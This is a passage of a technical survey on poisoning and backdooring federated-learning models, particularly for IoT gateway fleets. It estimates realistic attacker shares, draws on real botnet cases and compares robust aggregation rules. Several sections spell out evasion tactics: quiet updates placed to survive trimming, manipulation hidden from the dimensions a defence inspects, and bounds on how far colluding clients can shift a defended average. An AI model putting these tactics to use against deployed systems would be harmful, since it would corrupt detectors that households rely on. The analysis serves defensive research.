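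## How many compromised devices it takes in practice

In most experiments on model poisoning, the attacker controls at least a tenth of the clients, and often a fifth. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could take over that many in a real system. The main arguments that nobody could are about phones, and a phone system may have millions of times more devices than a fleet of household gateways.

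### A quarter of a billion phones

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known case that attack papers exaggerate. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which uses federated learning for its Gboard keyboard. Leading attacks at the time assumed that up to 25% of clients were compromised, which would be 250 million phones for Gboard, with its about a billion installations.

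The researchers also considered what such an attack would cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, rent a botnet (a network of infected devices controlled by one operator), or plant malicious code in a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade Android's malware scanning and pay engineers to keep adapting the code as the training tasks change. People with that much access could make money more directly from bank fraud, ransomware or stolen passwords. An insider who could reach a tenth of the clients through the app would probably control the server too.

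By one estimate, the realistic upper limit is 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires deeper access to the device. These limits are based on surveys of the field and discussions among experts rather than counts of infected phones.

### Small shares against plain averaging

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these shares on handwritten characters (the FEMNIST dataset), CIFAR-10 photographs and shopping records. All the attacks were untargeted, and the server used plain averaging.

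| Task | Simulated clients | Accuracy, no attack | 0.1% of clients poison their data | 0.01% of clients poison the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. The results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning. In the last column, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, and the researchers do not explain how they simulated that.

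Even more important, they reported the highest accuracy that the model reached in any round. Against plain averaging, their model-poisoning attacker multiplied its update by a factor such as 10²⁰, so that a single selected client could ruin the model. In the FEMNIST experiment, the server picked 50 of 34,000 clients in each of 500 rounds. With three or four compromised clients, it would first pick a compromised client after about 200 rounds on average. The accuracies in the last column may therefore largely describe the model before the attack reached it.

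An operator would still have a usable model if they tested every version and kept the best one, but not if their fleet of gateways put each new model into use immediately. The paper's conclusion that plain averaging "converges with high accuracy" is therefore less reassuring for such a fleet.

The results for robust rules are more convincing, because they stop a single huge update from deciding the outcome. With 1% of clients compromised, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, and capping the size of each update worked about as well as methods that need more computation. The researchers also ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised, to see whether slow poisoning would eventually succeed. Two of the three robust rules were unaffected, and accuracy under the third, the size cap, fell by less than 5%.

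These results don't cover backdoors, which Shejwalkar and colleagues left out of their experiments. They acknowledge in an appendix that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even in a system with state-of-the-art defences, whereas untargeted label flipping had no effect even on an unprotected system.

### Backdoors on uneven data and hardware

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues examined how backdoors perform under more realistic conditions. They simulated 100 clients. In each round, the server picked 10 at random and combined their updates by FedAvg without any defence. The researchers compromised 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% of the clients. The attackers could share information but could not see honest updates, and the researchers ruled out scaled updates as too conspicuous.

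The six datasets were CIFAR-10, FEMNIST, film reviews, news articles, shopping records and hospital records. Training lasted 2,000 rounds for the two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, and 500 for the rest. For each dataset, the researchers compared an ideal setting with a practical one. In the ideal setting, the clients had identical, reliable hardware and, except on FEMNIST, evenly mixed data. In the practical setting, the data was uneven, slower devices did less local training, and devices with poor connections sometimes failed to deliver an update.

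Papers on backdoors often report the success rate in the final round, when it may happen to be unusually high. Chen and colleagues instead averaged the success rate over the last tenth of training and measured how much it fluctuated.

Several backdoors succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets in the ideal setting, but results varied much more in the practical setting. On the hospital records, Neurotoxin and two other attacks did much worse than the backdoor based on rare inputs. Several attacks still had high success rates on CIFAR-10, the film reviews and the news articles. Adding compromised clients did not reliably help the attacker. Some attacks that worked well on average fluctuated widely from round to round, especially on the image and tabular data.

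Chen and colleagues conclude that the literature substantially overstates the risk, but their results support a narrower conclusion, that uneven data and hardware make many backdoors less dependable. As they describe the experiment, both settings used the same random selection and the same shares of compromised clients, so the difference between them is weak evidence of the effect of having fewer attackers. The ban on scaling also put one of the six attacks, model replacement, at a disadvantage, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found that their version failed without scaling.

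Chen and colleagues chart their backdoor results without giving exact figures, and they omit their results for untargeted attacks because those were incomplete. Their paper therefore cannot confirm or contradict Shejwalkar and colleagues' main finding. The two groups also disagree about what share of compromised devices is realistic. The smallest share Chen and colleagues tested was 1%, while Shejwalkar and colleagues set the limit at 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning.

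### How often the server picks a compromised device

A compromised client can only influence rounds in which it takes part. If the server picks $c$ of $N$ clients at random and $m$ of them are compromised, the probability of picking at least one compromised client is

$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{N-m}{c}}{\binom{N}{c}}$$

The fraction is the number of ways to pick only honest clients, divided by the number of ways to pick any clients. With 5 of 100 devices compromised and 10 chosen, it equals

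$$\frac{90\times 89\times 88\times 87\times 86}{100\times 99\times 98\times 97\times 96}\approx 0.58$$

so at least one compromised device takes part in about 42% of rounds.

If an attacker controls five devices, the server has about a 42% chance of picking at least one of them in a given round, and about a 1.2% chance of doing so in five consecutive rounds. Chen and colleagues argue that an attack lasting five consecutive rounds is almost impossible, with a probability of 0.001%, but that figure (0.1⁵) is the probability that the server picks one given device five times in a row.

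| Compromised devices out of 100 | Rounds with at least one of them | Expected number of such rounds in 500 | Probability for five given rounds in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50 | 0.001% |
| 3 | 27% | 137 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 42% | 208 | 1.2% |
| 7 | 53% | 267 | 4.3% |
| 10 | 67% | 335 | 13% |

The last column applies to five rounds fixed in advance. An attacker who can wait has far better odds. With five compromised devices, the chance of at least one such streak in 500 rounds is about 98%.

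Many backdoors do not require the attacker to take part in consecutive rounds. In the word-prediction tests described earlier, even an ordinary backdoor lasted 32 rounds after the attacker left. With five compromised devices out of 100, the chance that the server picks none of them for 32 rounds in a row is about one in 30 million, so the attacker would almost always get another turn before such a backdoor faded.

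Random selection is a much bigger obstacle to attacks that need several compromised clients in the same round. Chen and colleagues calculate that 71 of 100 clients would have to be compromised for the server to have a 99% chance of picking at least four of them in a round. With only five compromised, the server would pick four or more of them about once in 4,000 rounds.

### Few platforms include a defence

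Attackers also benefit if operators use no defence. The table gives details of the fourteen platforms that Chen and colleagues list.

| Platform | Developer | Secure aggregation | Listed defence against poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFF | Google | No | None |
| FLUTE | Microsoft | No | None |
| FATE | WeBank | Yes | None |
| IBM FL | IBM | Yes | Krum |
| MindsporeFL | Huawei | Yes | None |
| PySyft | OpenMined | No | None |
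| FedLearner | ByteDance | No | None |
| FedScope | Alibaba | No | Bulyan, Krum and others |
| PaddleFL | Baidu | Yes | None |
| FedScale | University of Michigan | Yes | None |
| FedML | University of Southern California | Yes | None |
| FedLab | University of Electronic Science and Technology of China | No | None |
| PFLlib | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | No | None |
| Flower | University of Cambridge | Yes | Bulyan, Krum |

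The table does not show how many users of IBM FL, FedScope and Flower turn on the listed defences. Some have good reason not to, because the defences can lower accuracy. When Shejwalkar and colleagues trained on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data without any attack, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 46.9% with Krum and to 81.1% with Bulyan, a related rule.

Chen and colleagues also use the table to argue against scaled updates. Most of the industrial platforms lack secure aggregation, so each client's update is visible on the server, and one that is a hundred times too large could be detected. But six of the fourteen platforms have neither secure aggregation nor a defence listed. Operators of these platforms could inspect the updates, but they would have to add the check.

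### Small fleets

The limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose make little sense for a small fleet, because a single compromised client is more than 0.1% of any system with fewer than 1,000 clients.

| Share compromised | A billion phones | 34,000 clients | 100 gateways | 20 gateways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 3 or 4 | Less than one | Less than one |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 34 | Less than one | Less than one |
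| 1% | 10 million | 340 | 1 | Less than one |
| 5% | 50 million | 1,700 | 5 | 1 |
| 20% | 200 million | 6,800 | 20 | 4 |

In a fleet of 20 gateways, one compromised gateway is already 5%. If every gateway trains in every round, there is also no random selection to keep the compromised one out of some rounds.

Cost makes a large attack on phones implausible, but it is a much smaller barrier when an attacker needs only 20 devices. At $25 each, 250 million phones would cost more than $6 billion, while 20 devices would cost $500. The attacker would still have to get those devices into the right fleet, which might be harder than buying them.

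Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of federated system. In one, the server picks a small fraction of thousands to billions of consumer devices in each round. In the other, up to 100 organisations, such as banks and hospitals, all take part in every round. The researchers consider model poisoning unlikely in the second kind because the participants have contracts and professional IT staff. A system of a hundred home gateways fits neither kind, because it has as few participants as the second but relies on households and manufacturers to keep them secure.

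### Devices that share firmware

A low average infection rate can also be misleading if many devices share a weakness. If each of 100 gateways independently has a 1% chance of infection, one is infected on average, and the chance of 20 or more is practically zero. Now suppose that 25 of the gateways run the same firmware, an attacker has a 4% chance of breaking it and taking over all 25, and the other 75 are safe. The average is still one infected gateway, but there is a 4% chance that the attacker controls a quarter of the fleet. In their study of household gateways, Nguyen and colleagues needed a compromised device in only a fifth of the homes to plant a backdoor that worked perfectly.

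Recent botnets show that large groups of similar devices can be compromised together. In its *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found that the BADBOX 2.0 botnet had infected more than ten million devices, and that its operators preinstalled malware on devices and sold access to them. These findings are preliminary and rest on evidence from Google, which had sued 25 unnamed defendants.

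According to the FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025), BADBOX 2.0 affected products such as TV streaming boxes, digital projectors, picture frames and vehicle entertainment systems. Criminals either installed the malware before the sale or hid it in apps that buyers had to download, usually during set-up. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) adds that the devices ran an uncertified, open-source version of Android without the company's security protections. They therefore lacked part of what makes phones hard to compromise.

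Preinstalled malware breaks DÏoT's assumption that devices leave the factory clean. Because DÏoT trains a separate model for each type of device, an infected TV box found in only 2% of homes may be in nearly all the homes that train the TV-box model, far more than the one half that Nguyen and colleagues took as their upper limit. The model would then learn the malware's traffic as part of the product's normal behaviour, even if nobody intended to poison it.

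Other cases also point to shared software. In November 2026, Google disrupted a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android devices and linked its firmware backdoor to a single manufacturer (The Hacker News, *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet*, 2026). *GreedyRat Turns Cheap Android TV Boxes Into a Bandwidth Black Market* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) describes a botnet with at least one infection route through a manufacturer's own firmware update. XLab, the security company that investigated it, collected the hardware addresses of 660,000 devices and found that 83.4% began with one of four prefixes. Hardware makers register these prefixes, so the infected boxes probably came from a few sources. XLab cautions that the boxes are white-label products and the registered companies may not be involved.

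XLab estimates that the botnet's operators may earn about $70,000 a month. One of their accounts had more than 450,000 active devices, which suggests they earn at most about 16 cents per device per month. The money comes mainly from renting out internet connections, and running one's own code on the devices would presumably cost more. Even so, renting infected devices could be far cheaper than buying phones for $25 each.

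### Infected routers and devices behind the firewall

In March 2026, police and prosecutors in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru and three other botnets. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports more than three million infected devices. Most were IoT devices such as video recorders, web cameras and WiFi routers, and the operators sold access to other criminals.

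The routers matter most for federated learning, because an infected router that trains a model is a compromised client. A home router's firewall also does not reliably protect the devices behind it. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that KimWolf, a variant of Aisuru, spread in a new way to devices inside home networks.

Takedowns may not last. Security experts told a US federal agent that the KimWolf botnet was operating again after the March seizures, according to the agent's sworn statement of May 2026 supporting charges against an alleged administrator (Peterson (2026), in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*). No court has yet tested the statement. Peterson also cites a message, allegedly from the administrator, about removing KimWolf's ability to flood targets with traffic because the flooding made infected devices unresponsive. Operators evidently have a commercial reason to keep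 infected devices working normally, and such devices can also keep taking part in training.

Attackers often get in through flaws that manufacturers fixed long ago. Much of the evidence comes from security companies, which sell protection against the threats they count:

- Routers and cameras accounted for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks in figures from Zscaler, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*, reports. A 13-year-old flaw in Linksys equipment still appeared in the traffic that the company blocked.
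- Known flaws with available patches are by far the biggest risk to connected devices, according to an industry report that Geller (2026), in *Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic*, covers.
- One botnet that Fortinet discovered exploits flaws catalogued between 2007 and 2025, as described in ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026).

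A count of active infections is more useful than a count of blocked attacks, which doesn't show how often attacks succeed. IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026) reports that China's national cyber-emergency team and the security company NSFOCUS found about 2,015 active devices in mainland China over six days in September. The botnet spreads through weak passwords and known flaws, including one in a router that dates from 2018. It is far smaller than BADBOX 2.0, but it has about twenty times as many devices as the 100-device fleets in most simulations.

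Mouri and colleagues cite earlier cases of silent malware to argue that an attacker could more realistically reach a significant proportion of clients by infecting real devices than by registering fake ones, which a server may screen out. The botnets show that malware can infect millions of devices, but not that it would infect 20% of any particular fleet, the share Mouri and colleagues usually simulated. The botnet totals cover devices of many makes in many countries, so testing that figure would require infection counts for the devices in one federated system.

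### No recorded poisoning in the botnet cases

According to the authorities, Aisuru, KimWolf and the other two botnets used infected devices to flood websites and networks with traffic, and some attackers demanded extortion payments. BADBOX 2.0 generated fraudulent advertising income and let criminals hide behind other people's internet connections, a practice that the FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) describes in more detail. The authorities do not report that anyone poisoned a federated model in any of these cases. Shejwalkar and colleagues and Chen and colleagues base their conclusions on simulations, and do not describe an incident in a deployed system either.

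The lack of a recorded case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Investigators usually find a botnet through the traffic it sends or the servers that control it. A manipulated update goes to the server the device normally contacts, and an operator who sees a small loss of accuracy has little reason to report it to the police.

The botnets' known uses support Shejwalkar and colleagues' point about incentives, because operators seem to prefer whatever earns money quickly. An intrusion detector may be an exception, since an operator who trained it to accept the malware's traffic would protect the infected devices that earn the money.

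## Aggregation rules that resist manipulated updates

A server that averages updates gives each client unlimited influence over the result. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved this in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) for every rule that takes a fixed weighted sum of the updates. A single attacker who knows the other updates can make the sum equal any model change. Researchers have therefore proposed many replacements for the average, but few platforms offer one.

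Suppose seven gateways with equal amounts of data train a shared model. For one parameter, the six honest gateways send changes of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.40. The 0.40 comes from a home with a device that few other homes have. The honest average is 0.15. If the seventh gateway is compromised and sends −2.0, the average drops to about −0.16, and the parameter moves in the wrong direction for everyone.

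### Norm bounding

Norm bounding shortens any update that exceeds a maximum length $C$ and keeps its direction:

$$\tilde\Delta_i = \Delta_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right)$$

The norm $\lVert \Delta_i \rVert$ is the length of client $i$'s update, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The server then averages as usual. With a limit of 0.20, the −2.0 in the example becomes −0.20 and the honest 0.40 becomes 0.20. The average is 0.07, which is too small but has the right sign.

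This rule requires no assumption about the number of attackers, because it doesn't remove them. Attackers who hold a share $a$ of the weight can still contribute up to $aC$ to the average in every round. The operator also has to choose $C$, and a limit that suits the early rounds may be far too high later, because honest updates tend to shrink as training converges.

### The median and the trimmed mean

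The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines them, for parameter $j$ and $n$ clients, as

$$u_j = \operatorname{med}\{\Delta_{1,j},\dots,\Delta_{n,j}\}, \qquad v_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{x \in U_j} x$$

where $U_j$ contains the values left after the server removes the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$. In the example, the median is 0.10. Trimming one value at each end removes −2.0 and 0.40, and the other five also average 0.10.

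Blanchard and colleagues point out that if $f$ of the $n$ clients are compromised, the median always lies between two honest values as long as $n > 2f$. The trimmed mean offers the same protection only if the server trims at least $f$ values at each end, so the operator has to estimate $f$ in advance.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) compares the errors of the trimmed mean and the median. The trimmed mean's error shrinks with more data about as fast as any rule's can. The median's error bound has an extra term that matters when each client has few examples, as a rarely used smart plug would, but the bound holds under weaker assumptions.

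### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. A simpler rule would pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues showed that two cooperating attackers can defeat it. One sends an extreme update that drags the average far from the honest updates, and the other sends that average, which the server picks because it always has the smallest total.

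Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. It gives each update a score,

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The server uses only the update with the lowest score. With seven gateways and $f=1$, each score adds up four squared distances. The value 0.10 scores 0.001, the honest 0.40 scores 0.35 and −2.0 scores about 17.6, so the server uses 0.10.

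Discarding all but one update wastes most of the honest clients' work. Multi-Krum instead averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. If $m$ is 6 in the example, it drops only the −2.0 update and returns 0.15, the average of the honest updates.

Both rules require an estimate of $f$, and Krum's proof requires $2f+2<n$, which allows at most two compromised clients out of seven or 48 out of 100. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a variant that compares each update with one more neighbour and tolerates any number of compromised clients below half. The server has to measure the distance between every pair of updates, which means 4,950 distances for 100 gateways, and this number grows with the square of the number of gateways.

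### A quiet value and a rare one

An attacker who expects such a rule will send a value closer to the honest ones than −2.0. Suppose the compromised gateway sends 0.085, slightly below most honest values. Trimming one value at each end then removes two honest values, 0.08 and 0.40, and keeps the manipulated one. The table shows the result of each rule. The honest values average 0.15 in both cases.

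| Rule | Attacker sends −2.0 | Attacker sends 0.085 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.157 | 0.141 |
| Norm bounding, limit 0.20 | 0.071 | 0.112 |
| Median | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Trimmed mean, one at each end | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| Krum | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping six | 0.150 | 0.098 |

Against the quiet value, the plain average comes closest to the honest average because the attacker barely moves it, while every other rule shrinks or discards the honest 0.40. Multi-Krum was perfect against the loud attack, but here the one client it removes is honest. Krum doesn't pick the manipulated value, but that value makes the lower end more crowded and shifts Krum's choice from 0.10 to 0.09.

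Whether losing the 0.40 matters depends on the model's purpose. A result of 0.10 suits five of the six honest homes. The sixth home's gateway takes part in every round, but the detector never learns the traffic of its unusual device and may keep raising false alarms about it. A server that receives only the numbers cannot distinguish this gateway from an attacker, so tightening the filter to block more manipulation also excludes more households with rare data.

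### Guarantees that depend on honest agreement

The mathematical guarantees weaken in the same way. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule $F$ by its worst-case error relative to the spread of the honest updates:

$$\kappa^{*} = \sup \frac{\lVert F(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n) - \bar\Delta_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert \Delta_i - \bar\Delta_S \rVert^2}$$

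Here $S$ is the set of honest clients, $\bar\Delta_S$ is their average update, and the supremum covers all possible updates and all possible choices of $n-f$ honest clients. The first proof that Multi-Krum is robust used this measure, nine years after the rule appeared. The same paper also shows that $\kappa^*$ is at least $f/(n-2f)$ for every rule, and that no rule is robust if at least half the clients are compromised.

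With three of ten clients compromised and Multi-Krum keeping seven updates, $\kappa^*$ is bounded between 3 and about 7.8. The worst-case distance between the aggregated update and the average of the honest updates is therefore 1.7 to 2.8 times the spread of the honest updates. No rule of this kind can guarantee a distance of less than 0.87 times that spread.

If honest clients differ a lot, even a good coefficient allows a large error. In the example, the five similar honest values have a spread of 0.014. Adding the unusual household's value of 0.40 raises the spread to 0.113, which makes the guarantee eight times looser.

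Krum's original proof makes the even stronger assumption that honest updates are IID and vary little compared with the length of the true gradient, the direction in which all the honest data together would move the model. For three attackers among ten clients, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires honest updates to typically deviate from the true gradient by less than about 11% of its length. The gradient shrinks as training converges, so the condition can fail late in training even on evenly mixed data.

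Dang and colleagues mention bucketing as a partial remedy. The server averages updates in small groups, which reduces the differences between honest inputs, then applies the robust rule to the averages. But a compromised update affects its whole group. If the server pairs up ten clients and three are compromised, the attackers can end up in three of the five pairs, a majority.

### Comparing updates with trusted data

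The limit of one half applies to rules that use nothing but the updates. FLTrust also uses a reference update $\Delta_0$, which the server computes in each round from its own small set of clean data. The server then gives each client a trust score and combines the updates as follows:

$$T_i = \max\bigl(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\bigr), \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\,\Delta_i$$

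The cosine is 1 for an update that points in the same direction as the reference, 0 for one at a right angle to it and −1 for one in the opposite direction. FLTrust ignores updates with a cosine of 0 or less and rescales the others to the length of the reference, so a client gains nothing by sending a huge update.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's reference update is (0.10, 0). If a client sends (0.10, 0.10), the server scales that update to the reference's length, which gives (0.07, 0.07), and weights it by its cosine similarity to the reference, 0.71. An honest client whose rare data affects only the second parameter might send (0, 0.40). That update has a cosine similarity of 0, so it has no influence, as if it came from an attacker.

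FLTrust sets no maximum number of attackers, and in the XFED tests it held up best of the rules mentioned earlier. However, suitable clean data is hard to find. The operator of a gateway fleet could record a few devices in a laboratory, but that traffic would reflect how the devices are used there, not in the homes. A comparison with clean data may also miss a backdoor, as ordinary accuracy tests do.

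*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris et al., 2025) uses trusted data more directly. The server tests each client's model on the data and ranks the models by error. Starting with the best one, it adds the next model to the average while the error keeps falling. This requires no estimate of $f$, and the researchers tested it with up to 80% of clients malicious. But these attackers worked independently and only flipped labels or added noise. The server also has to evaluate up to twice as many models as there are clients.

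### FedTether

Most IoT operators have neither a clean dataset nor a reliable estimate of $f$. *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) proposes a rule that requires neither and aims to remove only clear outliers, leaving ordinary differences between clients alone.

The server computes the coordinate-wise median $m$ of all updates and measures how far each update lies from it, as a squared distance $e_i = \lVert \Delta_i - m \rVert^2$. It then compares this distance with those of the other clients:

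$$z_i = \frac{e_i - \operatorname{med}(e)}{s}, \qquad s = \max\bigl(1.4826\,\operatorname{med}|e_i - \operatorname{med}(e)|,\; 0.5\,\operatorname{med}(e)\bigr)$$

The scale $s$ describes how much the distances normally vary. Its lower limit of half the median distance prevents it from collapsing towards zero in a small fleet, which would make harmless differences look enormous. A tiny constant, omitted here, rules out division by zero. The score determines the client's weight:

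$$\gamma_i = \exp\bigl(-2\max(0,\, z_i - 3)\bigr), \qquad w_i = \frac{\gamma_i n_i}{\sum_j \gamma_j n_j}$$

As in FedAvg, $n_i$ is the client's number of training examples. Scores up to 3, a range Al-Masri calls the dead-zone, do not reduce $\gamma_i$. A score of 4 cuts it to 0.14, and a score of 6 cuts it to 0.002. If no score exceeds 3, the result is exactly the FedAvg average. A second version adjusts the factor of 2 based on the largest score in the round, but the two versions performed about equally well.

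Al-Masri trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 25 rounds with ten clients, three of them compromised. The data was split unevenly among the clients, using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3. The compromised clients sent a slightly shifted update in the style of ALIE, reversed the sign of their honest update, or replaced it with large Gaussian noise. The table gives the final accuracy, averaged over five runs. RFA uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates.

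| Rule | Quiet attack | Reversed sign | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.681 | 0.551 | 0.094 |
| Median | 0.492 | 0.469 | 0.713 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.590 | 0.472 | 0.096 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.387 | 0.552 | 0.726 |
| RFA | 0.609 | 0.602 | 0.726 |
| FedTether | 0.685 | 0.600 | 0.724 |

Multi-Krum was among the best rules against noise and the worst against the quiet attack, even though it received the true number of attackers. FedAvg showed the opposite pattern. The seven-gateway example shows the same contrast on a small scale. The trimmed mean probably collapsed under noise because the server trimmed fewer than three values at each end. For about a quarter of the parameters, all three noise values would fall at the same end, and trimming two would leave one in the average.

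FedTether did well in all three columns, but against the quiet attack it only matched plain averaging, since the difference between 0.685 and 0.681 is far smaller than the variation between runs. It also roughly matched plain averaging in a larger test with 50 clients, 15 of them compromised and 20 taking part in each round. FedAvg reached 0.612, FedTether 0.601 and Multi-Krum 0.225.

The most important limitation is that none of these attackers adapted to the defence. They also didn't cooperate or observe other clients' updates, which makes the quiet attack weaker than the original ALIE. Al-Masri argues that an attacker who stays inside the dead-zone can do only limited harm, but restricts this argument to one attacker working alone.

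Because $s$ is at least half the median squared distance, an update under these formulas can always have 2.5 times that squared distance, or about 1.6 times the typical distance, without losing weight. Three attackers out of ten who all push in the same direction could then move the average by about 0.3 × 1.6 ≈ 0.5 typical distances per round. If honest updates vary equally in every parameter, that is about half a standard deviation in each. A shift of that size more than halved the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model in Baruch and colleagues' experiments. Their model and data were different, so this is only a rough guide.

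The dead-zone also may not protect a household with rare data. In the seven-gateway example, the honest update of 0.40 scores above 200 whether the attacker sends −2.0, 0.085 or nothing, so its weight falls to nearly zero. A real update has thousands of parameters, so one unusual value would matter much less. But a home whose traffic differs in many ways could still fall outside the zone, and FedTether would then give a different result from FedAvg even without an attack.

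### EnCAgg

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server knows at least two clients are honest, perhaps because they are in the operator's own offices. The server reduces each update to two numbers, using the two directions in which the updates vary most. It then groups nearby points with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. The distance between the points of two known honest clients determines how close points must be to count as neighbours. The server keeps the group that contains the known honest clients or lies closest to them.

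A small neural network then generates artificial points around the edge of this group to avoid losing honest outliers. If these points connect an isolated update to the group, a second round of clustering adds it back. The server gives the remaining real updates equal weight, so clients can't gain influence by overstating how much data they have.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients under a version of ALIE. The percentages of malicious clients are upper limits, because each attacker could choose each round whether to attack or behave honestly.

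| Rule | No attack | Up to 10% malicious | Up to 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0% | 37.1% | 16.8% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 16.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2% | 36.2% | 16.7% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 17.2% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 20.2% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.7% |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Krum coped with the quiet attack at 10% and plain averaging did not, whereas in Al-Masri's test FedAvg coped and Multi-Krum did not. Zhang and colleagues let the attackers share information, which makes averaging look worse. Their paper doesn't describe an uneven split of the data, and more uniform data across clients would make Krum look better. A ranking of rules from one such experiment is therefore a poor guide to how they will perform in another system.

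Unlike Al-Masri, Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the rule and could see honest updates. This attacker kept the two numbers the server examines close to normal and hid the manipulation in the other directions. EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.5% with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%, while the other rules fell to between 70% and 76% with 60%. These figures are too high for their CIFAR-10 model, so they probably come from tests on handwritten digits.

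The evidence that EnCAgg keeps honest outliers is weak. Removing the network that generates the bridges lowered performance by only about 0.1 points in a news recommendation task. The clients also sent an update after every batch of data, which adds up to 5,000 uploads for the CIFAR-10 model. Few IoT devices could send that many, and the method might behave differently with FedAvg's longer local training, which lets honest clients drift further apart.

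### FedSecure

In *FedSecure*, Alkazaz (2026) tested a related defence on intrusion detectors. The server groups the updates with DBSCAN, discards those outside the main cluster, and computes the geometric median of the rest. It then gives more weight to the updates that point in a similar direction to this median. The method requires no clean data, known honest clients or estimate of $f$.

The main tests used traffic recorded from 105 IoT devices and 100 simulated clients, ten of which took part in each round. The table gives F1 scores under label flipping. FedProx is a version of FedAvg that discourages clients from drifting from the global model but has no defence against poisoning. "Slightly uneven" means a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0, and "very uneven" means 0.1.

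| Data and attack | FedProx | Krum | FedSecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly uneven, no attack | 0.901 | 0.882 | 0.908 |
| Slightly uneven, 40% malicious | 0.651 | 0.734 | 0.861 |
| Very uneven, no attack | 0.805 | 0.642 | 0.842 |
| Very uneven, 40% malicious | 0.351 | 0.431 | 0.702 |

Uneven data alone lowered Krum's F1 by 0.24, more than the 0.15 drop the attack caused on slightly uneven data. In a separate backdoor test with 30% malicious clients and moderately uneven data, the backdoor succeeded 91% of the time under FedAvg and 12% under FedSecure.

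FedSecure still gives less weight to updates from honest minorities. With the paper's settings, an update that points in the same direction as the median counts $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much as one at a right angle to it. This weighting made the detector more accurate on average, but average accuracy doesn't measure how well it works in homes with unusual devices.

On a machine with a powerful graphics processor, the server took about 0.8 seconds per round, compared with 0.3 for plain averaging, or 2.8 times as long. Krum took 3.2 times as long as plain averaging, and the trimmed mean took 1.4 times as long. The IoT devices don't do this extra computation, and even a much slower edge server could probably handle it for a small fleet.

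Alkazaz writes that FedSecure reached an F1 score of 0.80 after 98 rounds on very uneven data with 30% malicious clients, which is inconsistent with the final score of 0.752 in another test with the same settings. The evaluation did not include attackers who cooperate or slowly increase their manipulation, and Alkazaz acknowledges that such attackers might evade the filter.

### When the server sees only the sum

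Every rule above requires the server to inspect individual updates, which is a privacy problem because an update can reveal something about the client's training data. In *SecureDyn-FL*, an attack on plain FedAvg correctly identified whether a record was in a client's training data 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding each update behind random numbers that cancel out in the total. Suppose gateways A, B and C want to send 0.10, 0.04 and −2.00. Each pair agrees on a secret number, say 5 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 8 for B and C. One gateway in each pair adds the number and the other subtracts it:

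- A sends 0.10 + 5 + 3 = 8.10.
- B sends 0.04 − 5 + 8 = 3.04.
- C sends −2.00 − 3 − 8 = −13.00.

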